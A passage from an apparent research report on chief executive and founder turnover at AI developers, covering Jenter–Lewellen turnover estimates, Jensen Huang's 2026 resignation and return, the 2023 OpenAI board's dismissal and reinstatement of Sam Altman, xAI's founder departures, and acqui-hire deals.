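Aran and colleagues therefore also used a statistical method, developed by the economists Jenter and Lewellen, that compares turnover after good and bad years instead of relying on what companies say. Dual-class chief executives left at a rate of 4.1% after a year in which industry-adjusted shareholder returns were in the top fifth, and 19.2% after a year in the bottom fifth. They assumed that none of the exits after top-fifth years were related to performance.

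Let *a* be the probability of leaving for unrelated reasons and *b* the probability of leaving because of performance. If the two are independent, the total probability is

*P* = *a* + *b* − *ab*

The last term avoids counting someone twice who would have left for both reasons. Solving for *b* after a bad year gives

*b* = (0.192 − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041) = 0.157

So about 16% of chief executives left because of poor performance after a year that bad. Averaged over good and bad years, performance accounted for 66% of exits at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones. This gap could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −46 to +56 percentage points. Under other measures of performance, the dual-class share was as low as 43%.

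These shares don't measure forced exits exactly. They include companies that were sold after a bad year and founders who quit because the job had become miserable, and they exclude anyone dismissed for misconduct while the company was doing well.

Still, the link between performance and chief executive departures matters for safety commitments that cost money. A frontier AI company that delays a model to keep a promise may fall behind its rivals and have a bad year. If AI companies behave like the ones in this sample, keeping the promise could put the chief executive's job at greater risk, even if the chief executive holds extra votes.

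### Turnover at large public companies

At public companies more generally, about one chief executive in nine leaves each year. Aran and colleagues cite three earlier studies with yearly rates of 10.5%, 11.5% and 11.7%, and a fourth that found 15.8% when it included exits caused by takeovers. The most recent appeared in 2021, so none covers the past few years. Counts from the matched sample extend to July 2025. For both kinds of company combined, turnover was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 11% in 2024, based on only 9 to 19 exits a year.

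Forced exits are much less common than exits overall. Dismissals made up about a quarter of the departures that Gentry and colleagues classified at large American companies. If 10.5% to 11.7% of chief executives leave each year, that share means 2.6% to 2.9% are dismissed. Jenter and Lewellen attributed 38% to 57% of exits in their sample to performance, or 4.4% to 6.7% of chief executives a year at their turnover rate of 11.7%.

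The lower estimate counts only dismissals that outsiders could identify, and the higher one includes some chief executives who were not forced out. A plausible range for forced exits at public companies is therefore about 3% to 7% a year, well below the 11% that Wasserman's figures imply for founder-CEOs of startups. The figures for dual-class companies are close to this range. Their overall turnover, excluding takeovers, is lower, at 7%, perhaps because their chief executives were 45 on average at the IPO and few were near retirement.

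### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Even a very successful founder can lose the job suddenly. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years, resigned on November 12, 2026. Nvidia supplies chips to AI developers, but this report does not count it as one.

The crisis had become public only days earlier. On Sunday, November 8, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. Two days later, Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to run it.

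Martin (2026) writes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that the investigation was prompted by press reports about Huang's relationship with an executive at an Nvidia partner. US officials reportedly believed the executive was a Chinese spy. The board stood by Huang at first. On November 11, the *New York Times* reported that he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who worked directly under him. In Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang apologized to staff for having been unfaithful to his wife. Meanwhile, according to Martin, some Nvidia resellers said that a few customers were uneasy and that at least one was holding back a purchase.

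The next day, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. The board thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions" and gave no reason for his departure. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive while the board searched for a permanent one. Harvey Jones, a former head of the software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

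Less than two weeks later, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in all three positions. By November 25 the board was itself under scrutiny for doing so, according to Oneindia's *Nvidia Board Joins Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny After Reinstating Embattled CEO* (2026).

At a frontier AI company, this would have counted as one leadership shock. It was probably also a forced exit, given the investigation and the timing, although the board never said so. A model based on performance would have given Huang a very low risk of dismissal, because Nvidia was one of the most valuable companies in the world. Personal conduct accounts for only about 15% of the dismissals in Gentry and colleagues' data, but good results offer little protection against dismissals of this kind.

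The case would also be easy to miss, because a researcher who compared Nvidia's chief executive at the start and end of November would record no change.

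## Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and could not make it last

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so on November 17, 2023. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The directors couldn't make OpenAI's staff stay without him or replace the money and computing power that came from Microsoft.

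Much of the detail about those days comes from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. At the trial in spring 2026, Musk's lawyers tried to show that Altman was dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers attacked how the directors had gathered their evidence. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but it was deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose and did not rule on the dismissal.

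### A board that no investor could outvote

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it. A nonprofit has no owners, as David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert for Musk's side, told the jury (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). So no shareholders could replace the directors, and Altman had no high-vote shares to protect him. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

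In early November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

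OpenAI's directors could also remove each other, which directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do. The bylaws let a majority of the board do this by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The three independent directors therefore needed only one insider to join them, and Sutskever did.

That majority of four was only a few months old. The board had nine members before three other directors left earlier in 2023, so four votes would have been one too few. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces parts of his testimony.

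### What the directors held against Altman

In its announcement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. Toner later told the court that there had been "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

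Toner gave some examples in a May 2024 podcast, which Fortune (2024) summarized. She said that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in 2022 without telling its board beforehand, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, which left them unable to judge how well those procedures worked.

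Several of the complaints involved the Deployment Safety Board, a committee that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

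The most disputed example is GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023. Toner testified that it came out without the committee's review and that Altman had told the board no review was necessary (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*). Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip the committee. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

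Sutskever had put the Turbo complaint in a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In his deposition, he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against one. He had believed Murati's account, and most or all of the memo's screenshots also came from her. The memo named several other people who could have confirmed or denied particular claims. Sutskever said it "didn't occur to" him to speak to those the lawyers asked about, and he spoke to none of them.

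None of this proves that the memo was wrong. Sutskever said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, though he had learned that secondhand information needs further investigation. But the directors relied heavily on one executive's account, and Sutskever thought they had rushed the process because they were inexperienced. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

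Murati's position is less clear. She accused Altman of telling different people opposite things and of undermining her, but according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Both could be true if she was willing to discuss a removal but never decided on one. Either way, the directors were about to put her in charge without a firm commitment from her.

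### Altman's account and the outside inquiry

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also called the directors' conduct a failure of governance. The evidence partly supports that criticism, since they voted before giving him a chance to answer the memo.

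After Altman returned, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that his behavior "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that it dismissed him because of a loss of trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. These findings favor Altman, but they show only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him, not that it had no right to.

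Outsiders can't check how the firm reached its conclusions, because OpenAI published no full report. Altman later said that the new directors had heard the details in oral briefings, but someone involved in the inquiry disputed this. Sutskever said that investigators had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but he was too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

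Taylor's role warrants some caution. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* describes text messages from the weekend after the dismissal in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should join a new board. Altman replied in court that he had needed reassurance before returning, and that the old directors had made the appointments. Both points are reasonable, but he still had a say in choosing a board that would investigate him.

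### From the vote to the settlement

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

On Friday, November 17, Altman learned on a video call that the board had dismissed him. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to remain an executive. Brockman quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three more departures, including the director of research.

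Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had little or no warning. Nadella told the court that he had known nothing in advance and called the board's conduct "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But in its first public statement, Microsoft stood by the board's choice and said it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (quoted in O'Brien, 2023).

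On Saturday, November 18, the directors began to discuss bringing Altman back. They agreed in principle to resign, but the deadline passed without a deal. That weekend they held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles, which he could not identify.

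Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had prepared to take in OpenAI's executives and much of its staff, according to The American Bazaar's report on Nadella's testimony.

On Sunday, November 19, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Murati tried to rehire them. The directors refused to reverse their decision. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and issued a statement defending the dismissal. Around 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask how things were going, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad."

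On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's employees. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed it.

By Tuesday, November 21, Shear had threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. That night the two sides announced an agreement, and OpenAI formally reinstated Altman as chief executive on Wednesday, November 22. Taylor became chair of a new board with Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four previous directors who stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024,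 after the investigation had ended.

### Why the board's legal power was not enough

After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, the board had four members. When Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority and could legally have kept Altman out permanently.

They had no such power over the people and resources that a chief executive needs.

| Who | What they could do | How credible it was |
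|---|---|---|
| The independent directors | Refuse to take Altman back | They had the votes, but most of the staff might have left |
| Altman and Brockman | Rebuild OpenAI's team elsewhere | Very credible once Microsoft offered them a home |
| Employees | Resign together | Uncertain on Friday, highly credible once they all had job offers |
| Microsoft | Hire the staff and carry on with OpenAI's technology | Very credible, since it had the computers, the money and a license |
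| Murati and Shear | Refuse to lead the company on the board's behalf | Murati campaigned for Altman's return, and Shear threatened to quit |

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much stronger. Hundreds of people find it hard to resign together if each has to look for a new job and can't be sure the others will follow. The offer let them move as a group to a company that already had much of what they would need to continue. Microsoft had built supercomputers for OpenAI and held a license to use and sell OpenAI's technology, as Piedmont Exedra reported from Nadella's testimony. Nadella said Microsoft would have kept its position in the technology even if OpenAI had imploded.

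Nadella also had good reason to avoid that outcome. Microsoft had $13 billion invested in OpenAI, and he testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. Microsoft didn't need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power, because OpenAI would have had little use for it without researchers.

Employees had money at stake as well. The dismissal put in doubt a sale of shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati signed despite her complaints. The letter is strong evidence that the staff did not want OpenAI to collapse, but much weaker evidence that they trusted Altman.

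The directors' last option was to let the company fail. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. She could be right in some circumstances, as Sutskever himself said, but he thought the actual circumstances were nothing like those. Letting OpenAI fail would probably have sent most of its staff to Microsoft to continue the same work outside the nonprofit's control, and the directors would have lost the check on the technology that they wanted to keep.

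Power shifted decisively away from the board between Sunday night and Monday. Altman already had strong support on Saturday, when the directors were prepared in principle to resign, but Microsoft had not yet made its offer public and Murati was still interim chief executive. By Monday evening the board had lost the support of Murati and Sutskever, and nearly all the staff could take jobs at Microsoft. Sutskever later called his reversal "a Hail Mary", an attempt to save OpenAI from destruction.

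Better preparation might have helped the directors. They had not secured Murati's support, and they gave employees almost no reason for the decision. Murati wanted the board to justify the dismissal before she would serve as interim chief executive. Toner thought Murati's support would have given the dismissal legitimacy, and testified that Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. If Murati had explained her concerns to them on Friday, some might have hesitated to sign the employees' letter, though it's impossible to say how many.

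When a company needs an investor's money, that investor can help remove a chief executive or keep one in place. Adam Neumann held most of the votes at WeWork but had to leave because the company needed SoftBank's money. Altman had only his own vote on OpenAI's board, but the company's dependence on Microsoft helped bring him back.

### A quarrel between founders or a conflict over safety?

Some of the evidence looks like an ordinary break between co-founders. The memo's main charge was that Altman lied to his executives, undermined them and set them against each other. In one example, Sutskever said Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman had also reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". Nadella, who couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors,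 suspected "jealousies".

Toner's place on the board was also in dispute. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products, and Altman complained to her about it. Sutskever thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Weeks later he and Toner voted together to dismiss Altman, so the four directors were hardly a long-standing safety faction.

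Other facts are hard to explain as a personal quarrel. Sutskever also wrote in his memo that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Several of the independent directors' examples concerned safety reviews. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business when the stakes for safety were about to rise. Directors who only wanted a more agreeable chief executive would have had little reason to consider handing OpenAI to Anthropic, or to say that OpenAI's destruction could serve the mission.

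The two readings are partly compatible, because the directors' central complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. This would be a serious problem on any board, but it mattered more at OpenAI because the directors' job included overseeing safety, and they depended on the chief executive for much of their information. Sutskever probably also had personal grievances, which the independent directors did not share.

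The dismissal is best described as the result of a dispute over oversight in which safety was one of the main subjects. There is little support for the claim that the board acted to stop a dangerous model. Press reports in November 2023 linked the dismissal to a research project called Q*, but Toner's statement that there was no single cause and WilmerHale's conclusion both count against this.

### How to count the case

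A count of leadership shocks should include these events once, as a forced exit that the board reversed after five days. The dismissal took effect, and two other people held the title of chief executive before Altman returned. "Failed removal" would be a better label for a vote that falls short or a plot that never reaches a vote.

Each crisis counts only once, so the handovers from Altman to Murati to Shear and back to Altman, along with Brockman's resignation, are all part of one event. If the rate is based on each company's first shock, the calculation includes OpenAI's years from its founding to November 2023, almost eight years, unless an earlier event also qualifies.

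The case does not count as a lasting replacement, because Altman returned to the job, but it permanently changed who supervised him. Three of the four directors who had judged him untrustworthy gave up their seats, and Altman had made the old board's departure a condition of his return. A dataset that tracks only chief executives would not include this change, so a separate entry should record it.

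## Leadership changes at AI developers since 2015

Eight of the sixteen AI developers in the table below have had at least one leadership shock. Six of those eight were smaller companies that never reached the frontier or fell behind it. Among the five developers that have trained the strongest models, only OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI have had a leadership shock.

An exit "by absorption" means a larger company hired the chief executive along with much of the staff. Founding dates and entries marked with a dagger (†) are based on general press coverage up to early 2026 and are less certain than the rest. Someone counted as present may have left since.

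| Developer | Founded | Company-years to December 2026 | Chief executive exits | Founders still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 11.0 | 1 forced, reversed after five days | 2 or 3 of 11 |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | 5.8 | None | 7 of 7† |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, counted from January 2015 | 11.9 | None | 2 of 3† |
| Meta's AI group | February 2023 | 3.8 | 1 unclear† | Not applicable |
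| xAI | March 2023 | 3.7 | None | 1 of 12 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 3.6 | None† | 3 of 3† |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 2.5 | 1 voluntary† | 2 of 3† |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | 1.8 | None | 2 of 6† |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | 3.4 | None† | 1 of 1† |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | 3.7 | None† | Unknown |
| Zhipu | June 2019 | 7.5 | None† | Unknown |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | April 2023 | 3.7 | 1 unclear† | Not applicable |
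| Stability AI | Late 2019 | 7.1 | 1 probably forced† | Unknown |
| Inflection | Early 2022 | 4.7 | 1 by absorption† | 1 of 3, on the board only† |
| Character.AI | November 2021 | 5.1 | 1 by absorption† | 0 of 2† |
| Adept | January 2022 | 4.9 | 1 by absorption† | Unknown |

The starting dates for divisions are debatable. Google DeepMind's 11.9 years include a long period before anyone sold general-purpose models. Counting only from its 2023 merger with Google's other main AI lab would give 3.6 years. Meta has had an AI research lab since 2013, but the table counts from 2023, when Meta set up a group to build generative models.

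### Departures that created OpenAI's rivals

Musk and Altman were the first co-chairs of OpenAI's board. Musk left the board in 2018 (Snappr, *Musk v. Altman*). OpenAI said he left because of a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work. Emails that OpenAI published years later pointed to a dispute in which Musk had wanted control of a planned for-profit company and the other founders had refused.

Musk's exit doesn't count as a leadership shock, since he was not chief executive and only one of eleven founders. It still had large consequences, because OpenAI lost a donor who had given $38 million, and Musk started a competitor five years later.

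Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's reorganization and remove both men from their jobs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also sought up to $180 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, though Snappr puts the figure at $150 billion.

Musk's case against OpenAI ended on May 18, 2026, after about three weeks of testimony. A nine-member jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. She said she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

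The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure, because Musk had missed a three-year deadline (Fortune, 2026). The verdict kept Altman and Brockman in their jobs. Musk said he would appeal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late*.

This lawsuit sought to remove a chief executive, so it meets the literal definition of a leadership shock. The totals below exclude it because Musk had no vote at OpenAI by then and was running a rival. If any outsider's request to a court counted, a hostile competitor could create a leadership shock by going to court. Including the lawsuit would add a second shock to OpenAI's record but would not change any rate based on first shocks.

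In late 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic early the next year. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision for a company had little point, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and build another.

None of Anthropic's founders was on OpenAI's list of eleven, so their departure from OpenAI doesn't count as a shock either. Yet it probably changed OpenAI's prospects more than Sam Altman's five-day removal in 2023 did. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was just over $40 billion, according to *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026).

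OpenAI's founders mostly left one at a time. Fortune (2024) reported that three of the eleven remained after John Schulman resigned in August 2024. Of those three, Altman and Brockman are still at OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba may be. Eight departures in almost nine years is a lot, but there is no sign that half the founders left within a single year.

Some leaders who leave come back. *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a picture of OpenAI's leaders, of whom only Altman was still at work a year later. Brockman, who was on sabbatical at the time, has since returned and is now more powerful than before.

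### xAI lost eleven founders and kept its chief executive

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, most of them researchers from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. All eleven had left by the end of March 2026.

| When | Who left | Reported reason or destination |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kyle Kosic | Joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | Not given |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Started a venture capital firm |
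| January 2026 | Greg Yang | Health |
| February 9–10, 2026 | Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba | Ba reportedly left amid tension over model performance |
| By mid-March 2026 | Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang | Not given |
| By March 27, 2026 | Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | Not given |

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) dates the first six departures, and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) covers the rest. Their dates for Wu's departure differ by a day.

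Seven of xAI's twelve founders left between August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Only three had left in the twelve months before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on February 2, so the leadership shock came after the sale, in the weeks before mid-March. A dataset that stopped following xAI at the sale would have missed it.

The sale itself did not change who led xAI, because Musk was chief executive of both xAI and SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Judged only by chief executive turnover, xAI would appear as stable as Anthropic.

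Musk described the departures as part of a planned reorganization and told staff that some people suit the early stage of a venture better than the later ones. The same day Zhang announced his exit, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026).

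Musk may not have planned all of this. Pohlen left only weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, and xAI reportedly paused the project. According to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Musk was soon looking through old rejected job applications for people to hire. Whether the departures were planned doesn't affect the count, because the threshold for founders makes no exception for planned ones.

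The Next Web argues that xAI's problems must have been organizational, since the company had plenty of money and more than 200,000 advanced chips. That is plausible, and reports of internal tension support it. But wealth may also have made it easier for founders to leave. The merger valued their shares very highly just as rivals were bidding for researchers, so a founder who was tired of the work had little financial reason to stay.

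xAI also lost its general counsel, finance chief and head of product engineering within about a year. Linda Yaccarino, who ran the social network X, left in July 2025, a few months after xAI had merged with it. She headed a different business under the same owner, so her exit is not in the table.

### Young labs that lost founders to bigger ones

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. Most accounts list five co-founders: Schulman, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Lilian Weng and Andrew Tulloch. Four of the five have left.

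Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The company had lost three of its six founders in about three months, before it was a year old. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Weng stepped down in July 2026, citing stress and illness, and rejoined OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

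The departures don't seem to have put investors off. Murati was still leading the company when it held talks in 2026 to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. A year earlier it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, not counting the new investment. Either investors thought Murati mattered more than those who left, or the price of any credible AI lab had risen enough to hide the effect of the departures.

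Tulloch soon decided to leave Meta as well, but delayed his departure until the company had launched its new Muse models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). He has left two employers in under two years, including one he founded.

Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence and one of its three founders, left in June 2025 and moved to Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company. Ilya Sutskever, who started the company after leaving OpenAI, took over as chief executive. His announcement implied that Gross's departure had been under way for some time, but the table lists it as voluntary and unplanned because the company was only a year old and a rival had hired Gross.

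### Deals that take the leaders and leave the company

In 2024, three AI developers lost their chief executives through a new kind of deal. In each case, a large technology company hired the startup's founders and many of its researchers, and paid the startup to license its technology. The startup used the fee to repay its investors and continued under a new chief executive, usually with less ambitious goals.

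Three large technology companies hired the founders of AI startups in 2024. Microsoft was the first, in March, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan from Inflection, along with most of the staff, for a reported sum of about $650 million. Amazon hired David Luan and other founders of Adept in June. In August, Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found Character.AI, for a reported $2.7 billion.

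Buyers like these deals partly because they are quick. An ordinary acquisition can wait months for competition authorities, who may block it. Regulators can still review these deals. In September 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was a merger, but allowed it.

Lists of acquisitions omit hiring deals because nobody bought the company. Lists of chief executives record them as a voluntary resignation followed by an appointment, with no sign that the firm had given up its original purpose. All three deals count as leadership shocks here because the chief executive left unexpectedly in each case.

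The exits may not have been entirely voluntary. Luan and Suleyman could have refused the jobs they accepted, but Adept and Inflection faced rising computing costs and much richer competitors, and might otherwise have run out of money. Adam Neumann left WeWork under similar pressure, although he received a payment rather than a better job.

The leadership change at Stability AI, a company best known for generating images, is the one in the table that most resembles an ordinary startup ouster. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024 and said he wanted to work on decentralized AI. The company was short of cash, and an investor had pressed him to resign in autumn 2023. Mostaque said he held a majority of the votes. If so, he was one of the founders who left despite keeping formal control.

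### OpenAI's executives and Greg Brockman in 2026

OpenAI's leadership changed more in 2026 than in any year since the 2023 dismissal, though the company kept the same chief executive. By August 21, Business Insider had counted thirteen senior departures that year. Chris Malone, the head of data centers, was the fourteenth to leave, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. The Next Web used a stricter test and counted seven departures or replacements since April.

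The changes began in April, when Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, took medical leave for a chronic condition. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) describes the reshuffle, in which Brad Lightcap also moved from chief operating officer to special projects. The head of the Sora video product and the head of science left that month too, according to Parekh. Simo stepped down in July, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health* (2026), but stayed on as an adviser.

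In August Lightcap announced that he was leaving to start something new, and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left after eight months. OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, previously president of the security company Wiz. Several safety team leaders also left that summer.

The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman called Dresser to tell her that her time at the company was ending, which would mean she was forced out. Publicly, Brockman praised her for leading the revenue team "through a formative period".

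*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI was overdue in clearing out underperforming leaders. Brockman has said that people scrutinize every departure from OpenAI more closely than they would elsewhere. Both accounts are probably partly right. Simo's illness was unrelated to strategy, while Malone left after OpenAI split his job among three people and moved him down a level.

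Greg Brockman gained authority in almost every leadership change at OpenAI. He took over the ChatGPT product business after Fidji Simo's departure (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*, 2026), and later most of the commercial operation. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, often says that everyone ultimately reports to Brockman.

Brockman now answers only to Altman, and Parekh describes him as running the company day to day. This reverses what happened in 2019, when Brockman lost most of his management duties as Altman became chief executive, according to *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on the technology site TechCrunch.

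These changes don't add a leadership shock to the table, because Altman keeps his title and no founder left. But Brockman's new duties are a better guide than Altman's unchanged title to who will decide whether OpenAI keeps a promise in 2027. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June and plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, so more changes may follow once it has public shareholders.

### Developers whose leaders stayed

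Demis Hassabis has led DeepMind since 2010. Since then, Google has bought it, merged it with another lab and made its models central to the company's main products. Shane Legg, another founder, was still there in 2025. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, went on leave in 2019, moved to a job at Google and left in 2022 to start Inflection, but his departure did not change who ran the lab.

Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (2026). Dean did not head Google DeepMind, so his departure was not a leadership shock. Alphabet is backing the new company, so Google has kept a financial tie to him.

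Anthropic has had one chief executive in almost six years. At the last count, all seven people it usually calls its founders were still at the company, as was Ben Mann, whom some lists include as an eighth. By then it had grown from a handful of researchers into one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and startup founders often lose their jobs during such growth.

Arthur Mensch has led the French company Mistral since he founded it with two others in 2023, and all three were still there when last checked. In China, Liang Wenfeng still ran DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin ran Moonshot and Zhang Peng ran Zhipu. Founders who don't run the company are harder to track at Moonshot and Zhipu, because English-language coverage rarely reports their departures. "None" in the table therefore means no known departure.

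Most of these records are short. At a replacement rate of 12% a year, which is typical of startups that have raised several rounds of funding, about 63% of founder-CEOs would still be in place after 3.6 years, so Mistral's record would be unremarkable for a startup. Hassabis's record is more unusual, since only about 22% would last the 11.9 years counted here.

Neither DeepSeek nor Google DeepMind has to raise money from venture investors, which also removes a common reason for leaders to be replaced. Liang funded DeepSeek through his hedge fund. Hassabis depends on Google DeepMind's parent company, which can replace him at any time but has had good reason not to.

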